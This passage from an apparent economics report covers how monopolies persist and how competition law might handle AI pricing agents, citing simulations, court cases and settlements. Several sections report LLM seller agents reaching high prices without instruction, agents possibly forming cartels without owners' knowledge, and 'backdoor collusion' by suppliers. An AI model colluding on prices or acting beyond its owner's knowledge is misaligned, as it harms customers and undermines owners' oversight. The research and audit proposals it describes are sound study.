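Some bad precedents end sooner than Easterbrook feared. The US Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one antitrust ruling that is now widely considered wrong, and ten years to overrule another. But its ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices lasted from 1911 to 2007, and scholars still disagree about whether it was a mistake. Three cases are too few to show how long a bad precedent typically lasts.

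The comparison also leaves out some of the harm from wrongly permitting a practice. Baker points out that such a ruling may fail to deter other firms from adopting it. The ruling can therefore help create other monopolies, even if new competitors soon end the first one.

### When the threat of entry is enough

A monopolist might charge a competitive price even if no rival arrives. In a contestable market, firms can enter and leave so cheaply that the threat of entry keeps prices down. Stiglitz (1987) describes how this could work in an industry where one large firm can produce more cheaply than several small ones. The firm must price at its average cost, because a newcomer could undercut any higher price.

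Suppose a ferry costs 100 a day to run and carries 50 passengers. A fare of 2 just covers the cost. If the operator charges 3, a rival can bring in its own ferry, charge 2.90 and make 45 on the first day. When the first operator cuts its fare, the rival can take its ferry elsewhere.

Now suppose the rival has to spend 10 on advertising, which it cannot recover when it leaves. If the first operator would cut its fare to 2 as soon as the rival arrived, the rival would lose at least 10, so it stays away and the fare can remain at 3. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and Baker cites Stiglitz's point that even a very small one may deter entry. A newcomer cares about the price after it enters, so a high price today may not attract it.

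Airlines once seemed a good example of a contestable market, because they can easily move planes between routes. By 1986 two of the theory's creators, William Baumol and Robert Willig, had conceded that the industry did not fit the theory perfectly. Industries that depend on research fit even less well because, as Stiglitz notes, research spending is mostly a sunk cost.

### Schumpeter against Arrow

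Even a lasting monopoly might benefit customers if it produced more innovation. Baker (2007) summarises the usual framing of this debate, which associates Joseph Schumpeter with the view that monopoly favours innovation and Kenneth Arrow with the view that competition does.

Schumpeter argued that a monopolist has money for research and can expect to keep the rewards. A firm with many imitators may not earn enough from an invention to pay for developing it.

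Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because some of the new profit only replaces what the monopolist already earns. Suppose the monopolist's profit is 100, and an invention would raise it to 120. The monopolist would gain only 20, while a newcomer that used the invention to take over the market would gain the full 120.

Arrow's reasoning fits a cycle of concentration and collapse better, because it explains why a dominant firm would become sluggish and why a newcomer would attack. But the monopolist in this example invests little because it has little to gain, not because it fails to notice change, and it might invest much more if a challenger appeared. If Schumpeter's side is right, customers get better products, but the leader also becomes harder to replace.

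In the 2015 article, Baker argues that Schumpeter's side overlooks how competition encourages research. Firms innovate to escape their rivals, and they spend more on research when those rivals do. Baker says the evidence shows that this pressure often matters more than the extra reward a monopoly could offer.

### Why an incumbent can outbid a newcomer

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may have more reason than a newcomer to acquire an invention. Suppose an inventor auctions the patent on a product that would compete with the monopolist's. The monopolist earns 100 while it is alone, but if a newcomer wins the patent, each firm earns 30.

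| | Profit if it wins the patent | Profit if it loses | Highest worthwhile bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Newcomer | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose a monopolist earning a profit of 100 bids against a newcomer for the rights to a new product. If the newcomer wins, competition reduces the two firms' combined profit to 60, or 30 each. The newcomer would therefore gain 30 from entering, while the monopolist would lose 70. The monopolist can win by bidding just over 30, which leaves it with almost 70, even if it never makes the new product.

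Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 by studying a race to make an invention so good that its owner would take the whole market. In such a race, nobody knows who will succeed or when. The monopolist keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer that earns nothing.

Delbono and Lambertini (2022) show in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* that a newcomer can also win an auction when there is no uncertainty. In their model, the second product can differ enough from the first to attract new demand. In one example, the monopolist earns 100 from its original product, and two competing firms earn 64 each. If the monopolist could make both products without extra cost, it would earn about 133, so it would bid up to 69 and win. If making both were inefficient and reduced its profit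 to 114, it would bid only up to 50, and the newcomer would win by bidding more.

*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) objects that firms can sell patents after acquiring them. In its first example, the firms would together earn 60 as competitors but 100 if one controlled both products, so a deal would give them an extra 40 to share. The more efficient inventor would then win the race, and the market would still become a monopoly. The newcomer would be as likely to buy out the incumbent as the reverse.

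### When a lead grows

Economists use the term "increasing dominance" when a leading firm's advantage tends to grow. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two kinds of earlier model. In some, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of making a discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all compete hard until one succeeds. In others, research outcomes are certain, and even a tiny lead lets a firm shut out its rival while behaving like a monopolist.

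Learning from experience can also protect a leader. Suppose a firm's cost per unit falls by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. A newcomer that has made 100 units has a cost of 10, and a leader that has made 800 has a cost of 5.12. If both make another 100, the newcomer's cost falls to 8 and the leader's only to about 4.93. The gap narrows because the newcomer's total output has doubled, while the leader's has grown by only an eighth. To keep its advantage, the leader has to win most of the new customers, which it can do by charging less than the newcomer's cost.

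When a firm uses data only to predict demand, each extra batch helps less than the one before. But Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents could keep improving with more data long after a human worker would have stopped learning from it. If so, a newcomer could not count on the leader's progress slowing. The argument is still theoretical, and it applies only if the leader can keep its data from others.

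### Breaking up the simulated computer leader

The history-friendly model of the computer industry, in which a firm like IBM comes to dominate mainframes, allows a direct test of whether breaking up a monopoly works. In the 2001 version, Malerba and colleagues split the leader in two after it had reached 75 per cent of the market. Each half received half of the money, engineers and accumulated advertising, and both kept the leader's technology. The result depended on how long the authorities waited:

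| Delay before the break-up | What happened to the mainframe market |
|---|---|
| 1 year | It soon became concentrated again, but less than without a break-up |
| 5 years | Concentration returned more slowly, and the HHI ended between 6,000 and 7,000 |
| 10 years | One half became dominant, and the HHI ended about as high as without a break-up |
| 20 years | The two halves went on sharing the market |

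The leader often had no competitors yet when it was broken up after one year. After five years, the other firms had entered the market, and the two halves of the leader were not much larger than those firms. After ten, both halves were already far ahead of everyone else. The break-up after 20 years lasted because the technology had almost reached its limits, which left neither half much room to pull ahead.

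Concentration returned after the break-up with three of the four delays. The break-up was more effective when buyers did not favour the most popular computer. In those runs, concentration was already lower before the break-up and did not rise again afterwards. *Competition and industrial policies in a 'history friendly' model* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 2001) likewise concludes that weaker customer loyalty would have made antitrust more effective, though one firm would still have led the market.

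Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2006) added computer chip makers to a later version of the model in *Public Policies and Changing Boundaries of Firms in a “History Friendly” Model*. They split the leader once, as soon as it reached 70 per cent, and this had no effect on average concentration over 100 runs. They don't say how many runs returned to monopoly, but probably nearly all did, because the final HHI for mainframes hardly varied between runs without the policy, and their checks found similar variation with it.

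Other policies had more effect in this version, but each had a drawback:

- Open standards, which stopped buyers from following the crowd, greatly reduced concentration. However, the best mainframes were worse, because the smaller leader spent less on research.
- Sharing knowledge between firms reduced concentration in chips and PCs, but not in mainframes, and it slowed technical progress.
- Bringing in 12 new firms every 20 years reduced concentration among chip makers without displacing their leader. It did nothing for mainframes.

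In an experiment with the original model, Malerba and colleagues raised the number of firms initially trying to enter the market from 6 to as many as 100. A dominant firm still emerged in every case, but with many early entrants it was more often a newcomer that used microprocessors. Entry may therefore change which firm holds a monopoly without ending the monopoly. Newcomers did best when the early leader had a close rival, was still far from the limits of the old technology, or had developed its computers in a direction that suited customers poorly.

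A break-up in one market can also affect another. In the 2001 version, splitting the mainframe leader made the PC market less concentrated, partly because an early split let both halves enter it. In one scenario from 2006, one half of the old leader used its brand to dominate PCs and then made its own chips, which wiped out the independent chip makers. But this scenario assumed that the firm's arrival would make PC buyers more loyal to popular brands, and that the chip makers had no other customers.

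Malerba and colleagues conclude that giving rivals an equal start is not enough if the leader also improves faster. Rivals may need help to improve faster than the leader. The simulations cannot test Easterbrook's worry about condemning good practices, because the simulated authorities act on market share alone and never decide whether a practice is harmful.

### Entry into markets run by agents

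Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing. A new shop can rent an agent by the month or start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. If the shop fails, it can stop paying, so little of that cost is sunk. Cheap copying also makes it harder for an incumbent to buy off challengers. In the patent example, paying 30 each to keep out three newcomers would leave the monopolist with only 10 of its 100.

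A newcomer must also win customers before the incumbent responds. Pricing software can match a lower price within seconds, which would make the ferry operator's brief raid impossible. But the Claude and Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment rarely responded to a rival's price cut, so a newcomer might have longer to win customers from them than from a program that matches every cut.

New shopping assistants can enter the market very quickly, as the rise of Meta's Muse on Forter's network shows. But Meta already had an enormous audience, so its rise is weak evidence that a start-up could do the same.

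Several barriers remain even when copying is cheap.

The computing power needed to train an advanced model costs so much that, according to Hadfield and Koh, governments and universities cannot reproduce the leading models. If the model fails, a developer cannot recover most of that money. The expense is a serious barrier for a company that wants to develop its own model, but a small one for a shop that rents an agent.

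An established firm can train its agents on records of its own past work, which a newcomer lacks. Customers may also prefer agents with a long history of good behaviour. Hadfield and Koh warn that records of agents' past behaviour can cause inefficient herding towards a few agents, and suggest that erasing some of these records might help.

Hadfield and Koh expect that agents may need a registered identity, a licence, or permission to trade on approved platforms. These rules could make agents safer and easier to hold responsible. They would also let whoever controls access delay or exclude a competitor, much as Microsoft did with Netscape's browser.

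Many sellers may depend on a few companies for the base models that run their agents. In the 2006 computer model, a dominant chip maker helped keep the PC market competitive, because every PC maker could buy the same chips. A shared base model could likewise keep sellers evenly matched while its supplier became very powerful. But Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a supplier sells agents that are good at keeping their users' prices high.

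Large companies may be the most likely source of new competition. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which a fall in coordination costs suddenly replaces many specialised firms with a few large ones, each active in many industries. Those firms could challenge each other in any single market, even as ownership across the whole economy became more concentrated.

The error-cost argument could therefore favour different treatment for assistants and base models. If the leading assistant changes every two years and a bad precedent lasts ten, then with the error costs used earlier, a judge should be at least 83 per cent sure before condemning a practice. If the leading supplier of base models stays on top for 20 years, the threshold is only 33 per cent. No one yet knows which duration is realistic, because the markets are so new.

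### When AI shoppers choose the same product

A monopoly can also persist if buyers' assistants keep choosing the established product. Suppose ten equally good products each have 10 per cent of a market, which gives an HHI of 1,000. Then half of all shoppers start using one assistant that always buys the same product. That product's share rises to 55 per cent, the others fall to 5 per cent each, and the HHI becomes 3,250.

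If five equally popular assistants served the same half of the market and each had a different favourite, the HHI would be only 1,250. The number of assistants matters less if they all favour the same product, or if they pay close attention to what each user wants, since people's tastes differ.

Forter's figures show that a few assistants place most agent orders on its network, but not which products they buy. The best evidence on demand is indirect. In both the simulated computer industry and the Crash, sales became more concentrated when buyers compared offers more closely. Real assistants' choices may be more scattered than in these models, because real assistants also have to interpret vague requests, and Visa's agents often failed to find a suitable product.

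To measure the effect, researchers can give several assistants and a group of people the same shopping requests and compare the resulting market shares. They also need to vary the order and descriptions of the products. Otherwise, the assistants might choose a product because it appears first on the page and not because they prefer it.

Concentrated demand could weaken a monopolist. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Shota Ichihashi and Alex Smolin in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. An assistant used by half of all shoppers could similarly tell a seller to cut its price or lose them. Shoppers would benefit only if the assistant worked for them, since its owner could instead ask the seller for a payment.

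A seller that depends on one assistant can also lose its position suddenly. If an update changes which product the assistant picks most often, the leading product in the example falls from 55 per cent of the market to 5 per cent, losing about 91 per cent of its sales. Those sales go to another product, so the leader can fail even if total demand does not fall.

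## What competition law can do about AI agents

In the United States, a firm doesn't break competition law merely by winning most of a market with a better product, or by charging a high price once it has a monopoly. Liability depends on how a firm gained or protected its position and on how sellers arrived at their prices. The two water sellers break the law if they agree to charge the monopoly price of 8, but generally not if each arrives at 8 by watching the other, although their customers pay the same in both cases.

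### Agreement and independent choice

American price-fixing cases rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms of most agreements against their benefits, but they treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal whatever its benefits.

Conspirators rarely leave direct proof of an agreement, so plaintiffs can rely on indirect evidence. Matching prices alone are not enough, because sellers acting independently may also match each other's prices. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three "plus factors" that can point to an agreement: a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy.

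A practical reason for drawing the line here is that a court can order sellers to stop talking to each other, but it can't sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices.

Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted since the 1970s that each firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. But a message sent through shared software can be enough to establish a concerted practice. In January 2016 the court ruled on Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system that had told travel agencies about a cap on discounts. It held that if an agency knew of the message and did not distance itself from it, a court may presume that the agency took part in the concerted practice.

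### Where AI sellers would fall

Competition law is easiest to apply when agents agree on a price in messages. Such an agreement is illegal even if one of them breaks it at once, so Sol's one-cent price cut in the vending-machine match would not have been a defence. A proposal that nobody accepts is not an agreement, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue it under a separate law against unfair methods of competition.

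It is harder to say whether an agent's promise binds its owner. In a speech in May 2017, Maureen Ohlhausen, then the acting head of the FTC, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to do something for a firm, an algorithm probably isn't either. Firms are normally liable for what employees do in their jobs, and courts may well treat agents the same way. The recent software cases don't settle this, because they concern firms that chose to use a shared pricing product, not an agent that formed a cartel without its owner's knowledge.

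Agents that only watch each other's prices are usually acting lawfully, and most of the collusion experiments with LLM sellers involve agents of this kind. The plus factors are hard to apply to such sellers. Some of the sellers that Tran and Yu trained acted against their own interest by passing up profitable price cuts, but they had not conspired with anyone. Private notes are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because a seller that understands the market can write that it expects its rival to hold a high price without having agreed to anything.

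Telling an agent only to maximise profit is an ordinary instruction. It doesn't turn parallel pricing into an agreement, and it probably doesn't excuse the owner if the agent forms a cartel by email. What the owner learns later could matter more than the instruction, because an owner who reads in the logs that the agent has joined a cartel and leaves it running would have a hard time denying responsibility.

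Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that agents could read each other's source code and act on it. Suppose each water seller publishes a program that charges 8 if the rival's program is identical and 6 otherwise. Both charge 8 from the first round. A seller that changes its program faces a rival charging 6, so it earns at most 32 instead of 36. Publishing the program works much like making an offer, and running an identical one works much like accepting it, even though the sellers never exchange a message in the usual sense.

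### Sellers that share a vendor

In a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a supplier or other business they all deal with (the hub). The plaintiff has to show an agreement among the competitors themselves (the rim), not just a contract between each competitor and the hub.

The Third Circuit applied this idea to software on 29 July 2026. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels sent current, confidential data on prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker, which combined the data and recommended a rate to each hotel. They say the hotels accepted its recommendations 90 per cent of the time. They also say the hotels used to offer cheap rooms to attract gamblers, so keeping rates high was a sharp change. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no rim. The appeals court disagreed and let the case proceed, but the guests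 still have to prove their allegations.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals court had let an algorithmic price-fixing claim get this far before. On 15 August 2025, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had rejected a similar case in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), which concerned competing Las Vegas hotels that had independently licensed the same vendor's software. The US government had filed a brief supporting the hotel guests in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined on 20 April 2026 to review the decision.

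The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Las Vegas guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, according to Mondaq, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the hotels had agreed with one another. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that the central question is whether competitors contributed confidential data that the software then pooled.

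The best-known case of this kind involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed on 24 November with a proposed settlement, alleges that landlords shared confidential data through the software and that RealPage designed it to align their rents. Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on rent decreases must match the limit on increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

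RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that a judge approved the settlement, at least provisionally, in May 2026. The government has also pursued the landlords. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against the property manager Willow Bridge, filed on 6 July, would bar the company from agreeing, even tacitly, with other landlords on which pricing product to use.

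Two shops that rent the same LLM are spokes connected to a common hub, but sharing a model does not by itself create a rim, meaning an agreement between the shops. An antitrust case would be stronger if the vendor used one shop's confidential costs or planned prices to advise the other. The vendor could also do this gradually by training a pricing assistant on its clients' recent records, which is why the 12-month rule in the RealPage settlement matters. But the settlement binds only RealPage, and the Justice Department says that the right limits depend on the industry. Rules on confidential data would also have made no difference in most of the pricing experiments, because the LLM sellers reached high prices by watching public prices.

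### California's law and official statements

The California Legislature's *AB 325* amended the state's antitrust law on 6 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and using one while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and draws on competitor data. Plaintiffs also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should survive an initial motion to dismiss.

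Under California's AB 325, an LLM that two shops use to analyse each other's prices might count as a common pricing algorithm. But a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion, so one commentary on Mondaq doubts that the law bans much that was previously legal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), which analyses an earlier draft, likewise says that the bill "clarifies" existing law. The law does not cover tacit collusion between two separately run agents. New York also passed a law in October 2025, but it covers only software that sets rents.

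Official statements have so far dealt with pricing tools more than with agents that act by themselves. When the Justice Department announced the RealPage settlement, its antitrust chief, Abigail Slater, said, "Competing companies must make independent pricing decisions". The European Commission says in its 2023 guidelines that a firm is liable for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee under its direction. Neither statement makes it illegal for agents to reach a high price independently.

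### Three proposals for closing the gap

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding rivals that cooperate and punishing those that cut prices. Courts can't observe a person's pricing strategy directly, so they look for messages between competitors. But investigators can test a program's strategy, as Tran and Yu did when they forced one seller to cut its price and watched how the other responded.

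One objection to banning sellers from punishing price cuts is that competitive sellers also respond to them. In Tran and Yu's market, even a seller that cared only about current profit would have partly matched a cut, so the ban would have to distinguish precisely between responding and punishing. It would also miss many LLM sellers, which kept prices high without punishing anyone.

In 2024, Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed an audit that avoids this problem because it doesn't require evidence of punishment. The auditor uses the seller's records to check, for each price it charged, whether it would have earned more at another price given what its rivals were charging. The shortfall is called regret. If both water sellers charge 8, each earns 36 but could have earned 40.50 by charging 6.50, so each has a regret of 4.50 per round and fails the audit. At the competitive price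 of 6, each seller's regret is zero.

Any audit has to allow for small errors, and a patient seller can exploit that. Suppose one water seller commits to charging 6.29 and the other responds with its most profitable price, about 6.07. Both earn more than they would at 6. Changing its price would raise the first seller's profit by at most about half a per cent, so both sellers would pass an audit that allows errors of 1 per cent. The overcharge is small in this market, but it doesn't require an agreement or a threat.

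Sellers that are merely incompetent can also fail the audit. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment, which priced far above the monopoly level, would have had high regret. And the auditor needs to know each seller's costs and how customers respond to prices, which are much harder to establish in a real shop than in a simulation.

An auditor could also test an agent before a firm deploys it, but the results may depend on details unrelated to competition. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026), who work for Brazil's competition authority, simulated two LLM sellers in a market where the competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8, as in the water example. The sellers settled above the competitive price without being told to collude, but the results differed between English and Portuguese. A pricing agent that passes a test in one language might therefore fail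 it in the other.

The third proposal is to hold the firm that deploys an agent liable for what the agent does. This would stop firms from blaming the software and give them a reason to check it. But they would still not be liable for high prices that agents reach independently, unless those prices became illegal. Courts would then have to decide which prices are too high, and firms could face penalties for results they neither wanted nor foresaw.

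### Published rules with automatic penalties

A market operator could also write its own rules and enforce them while the agents trade. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested this in the Cournot market where Lin and colleagues had seen two firms divide two products between them without exchanging messages. Each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse.

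Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, dividing up products and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but there were no penalties.

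In the third condition, a simple program checked the market for signs of collusion every round. It looked for firms that changed output in step, output that barely differed between firms, high concentration, and firms that specialised in one product. Penalties began with a warning, then rose to fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, after which a firm could be suspended for five rounds. Firms could reduce their penalties by diversifying again. Each round, every firm saw its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

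The collusion score in the table runs from 0 to 4 and combines concentration with specialisation. The HHI figures are approximate conversions from the published results. Under competition, the cheaper producer would sell about 64 per cent of each product, which gives an HHI of about 5,400.

| | No rules | Written rules only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
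| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| HHI for each product | 8,000 | 7,600 | 6,300 |
| Total profit of both firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. Written rules alone made little difference on average, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with them (3.60) than without (2.93). In Keppo and colleagues' market, an instruction against collusion failed in the opposite direction, pushing two GPT-5 Mini sellers below the competitive price.

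The reasoning behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying once

p × S ≥ G,

where p is the chance that the monitor catches it, S is the cost of the penalty, and G is the extra profit per round from colluding. The water sellers each gain 4 a round by colluding, so if the monitor catches them one time in four, the penalty has to cost at least 16.

The penalties did not immediately deter the firms. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The firms seem to have learned partly from being fined.

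It is also unclear how much customers gained. The score measures the same things that the program punished, and firms received notices to diversify, so a lower score mainly shows that they did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report prices, and the fall in profit includes the fines. The enforced condition also gave firms regular feedback, which the written rules did not. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines contributed.

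The program never had to prove an agreement, so such rules could reach tacit collusion, which existing law mostly can't. A marketplace could impose them on its sellers by contract, but an American regulator would probably need a new statute. The rules could also punish honest sellers, because a firm that won most of the sales of a product by making it more cheaply would trigger the same alarm as a cartel member.

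The experiment had only two firms, with no entry and no bankruptcy, so it provides little evidence about concentration over time. One penalty, suspending a firm, made concentration worse by leaving its rival with a monopoly for five rounds. This happened 12 times. The program rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

### When a price is too low

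Competition law can also punish a single firm for charging too little. The US Supreme Court set the test for predatory pricing in 1993. The plaintiff has to show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost, and that the seller was likely enough to recoup its losses by charging more later. As in the error-cost argument, the test is strict partly because a mistaken ruling would punish the low prices that competition should produce.

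Suppose one firm in the Crash sells to all 30 daily shoppers at 0.90 when each unit costs 1. Including overhead, it loses 5 a day before tax, or 300 over 60 days. If its rivals then fail and it charges 3.42, it makes about 70 a day and recovers the 300 in less than five days. If new firms enter and keep its price down to 1.10, it makes 1 a day and needs 300 days to recover the loss.

Recoupment depends on how easily newcomers can enter the market, so an agent could meet that part of the predatory pricing test without planning to recoup. But a plaintiff alleging attempted monopolisation must also show an intent to gain a monopoly. Courts can infer intent from conduct, but there may have been none if the owner asked only for profit and the agent cut prices only to match its rivals.

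The price wars in the Crash would be especially hard to prosecute. Five equal firms undercut each other, and nobody could have known in advance which would survive. A bankrupt firm that sued one of its rivals would struggle to show that this particular rival had been likely to win a monopoly, and the bankrupt firm would probably have been selling below cost too.

EU law is stricter, but only for firms that already dominate a market. Under a 1991 ruling by the Court of Justice, a dominant firm that charges less than its average variable cost (the costs that rise with output, averaged per unit) is presumed to be abusing its position. A price between that and average total cost is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The court confirmed in 2009 that the European Commission need not prove that the firm could recoup its losses. A dominant seller whose agent cut prices below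 average variable cost without any plan could therefore break EU law but avoid liability in the United States. The firms in the Crash started out equal, so neither system would have stopped their price war.

In the United States, the lone surviving firm can legally charge a high price if it did nothing unlawful to become a monopolist. The EU can treat a dominant firm's unfairly high price as an abuse, though such cases are rare.

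Concentration among vendors may be easier to challenge. In the RealPage case, the Justice Department also alleged that RealPage had monopolised, or tried to monopolise, the market for rent-setting software. It argued that competitors could not match the company's store of confidential data without similar agreements with landlords. A similar claim against a supplier of pricing agents would need evidence that the supplier acted unlawfully, not just that its model was popular.

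Rules against collusion could make crashes more likely. Under the proposed judgment, Willow Bridge could not use another company's pricing product with a built-in price floor unless Willow Bridge or the property's owner had chosen the floor. This makes sense for rents, because a vendor's floor can keep competitors' prices up together. But in the Crash, bankruptcies became rare among the Gemini firms only when all five had instructions to cover their costs and ignore rivals' price cuts. A seller could lawfully adopt such a policy by itself, but competitors who agreed to adopt it together would risk a price-fixing case. Large fines could also make crashes more likely, because a seller with the Crash's starting cash of 500 could not pay the experiment's minimum fine of 200 three times.
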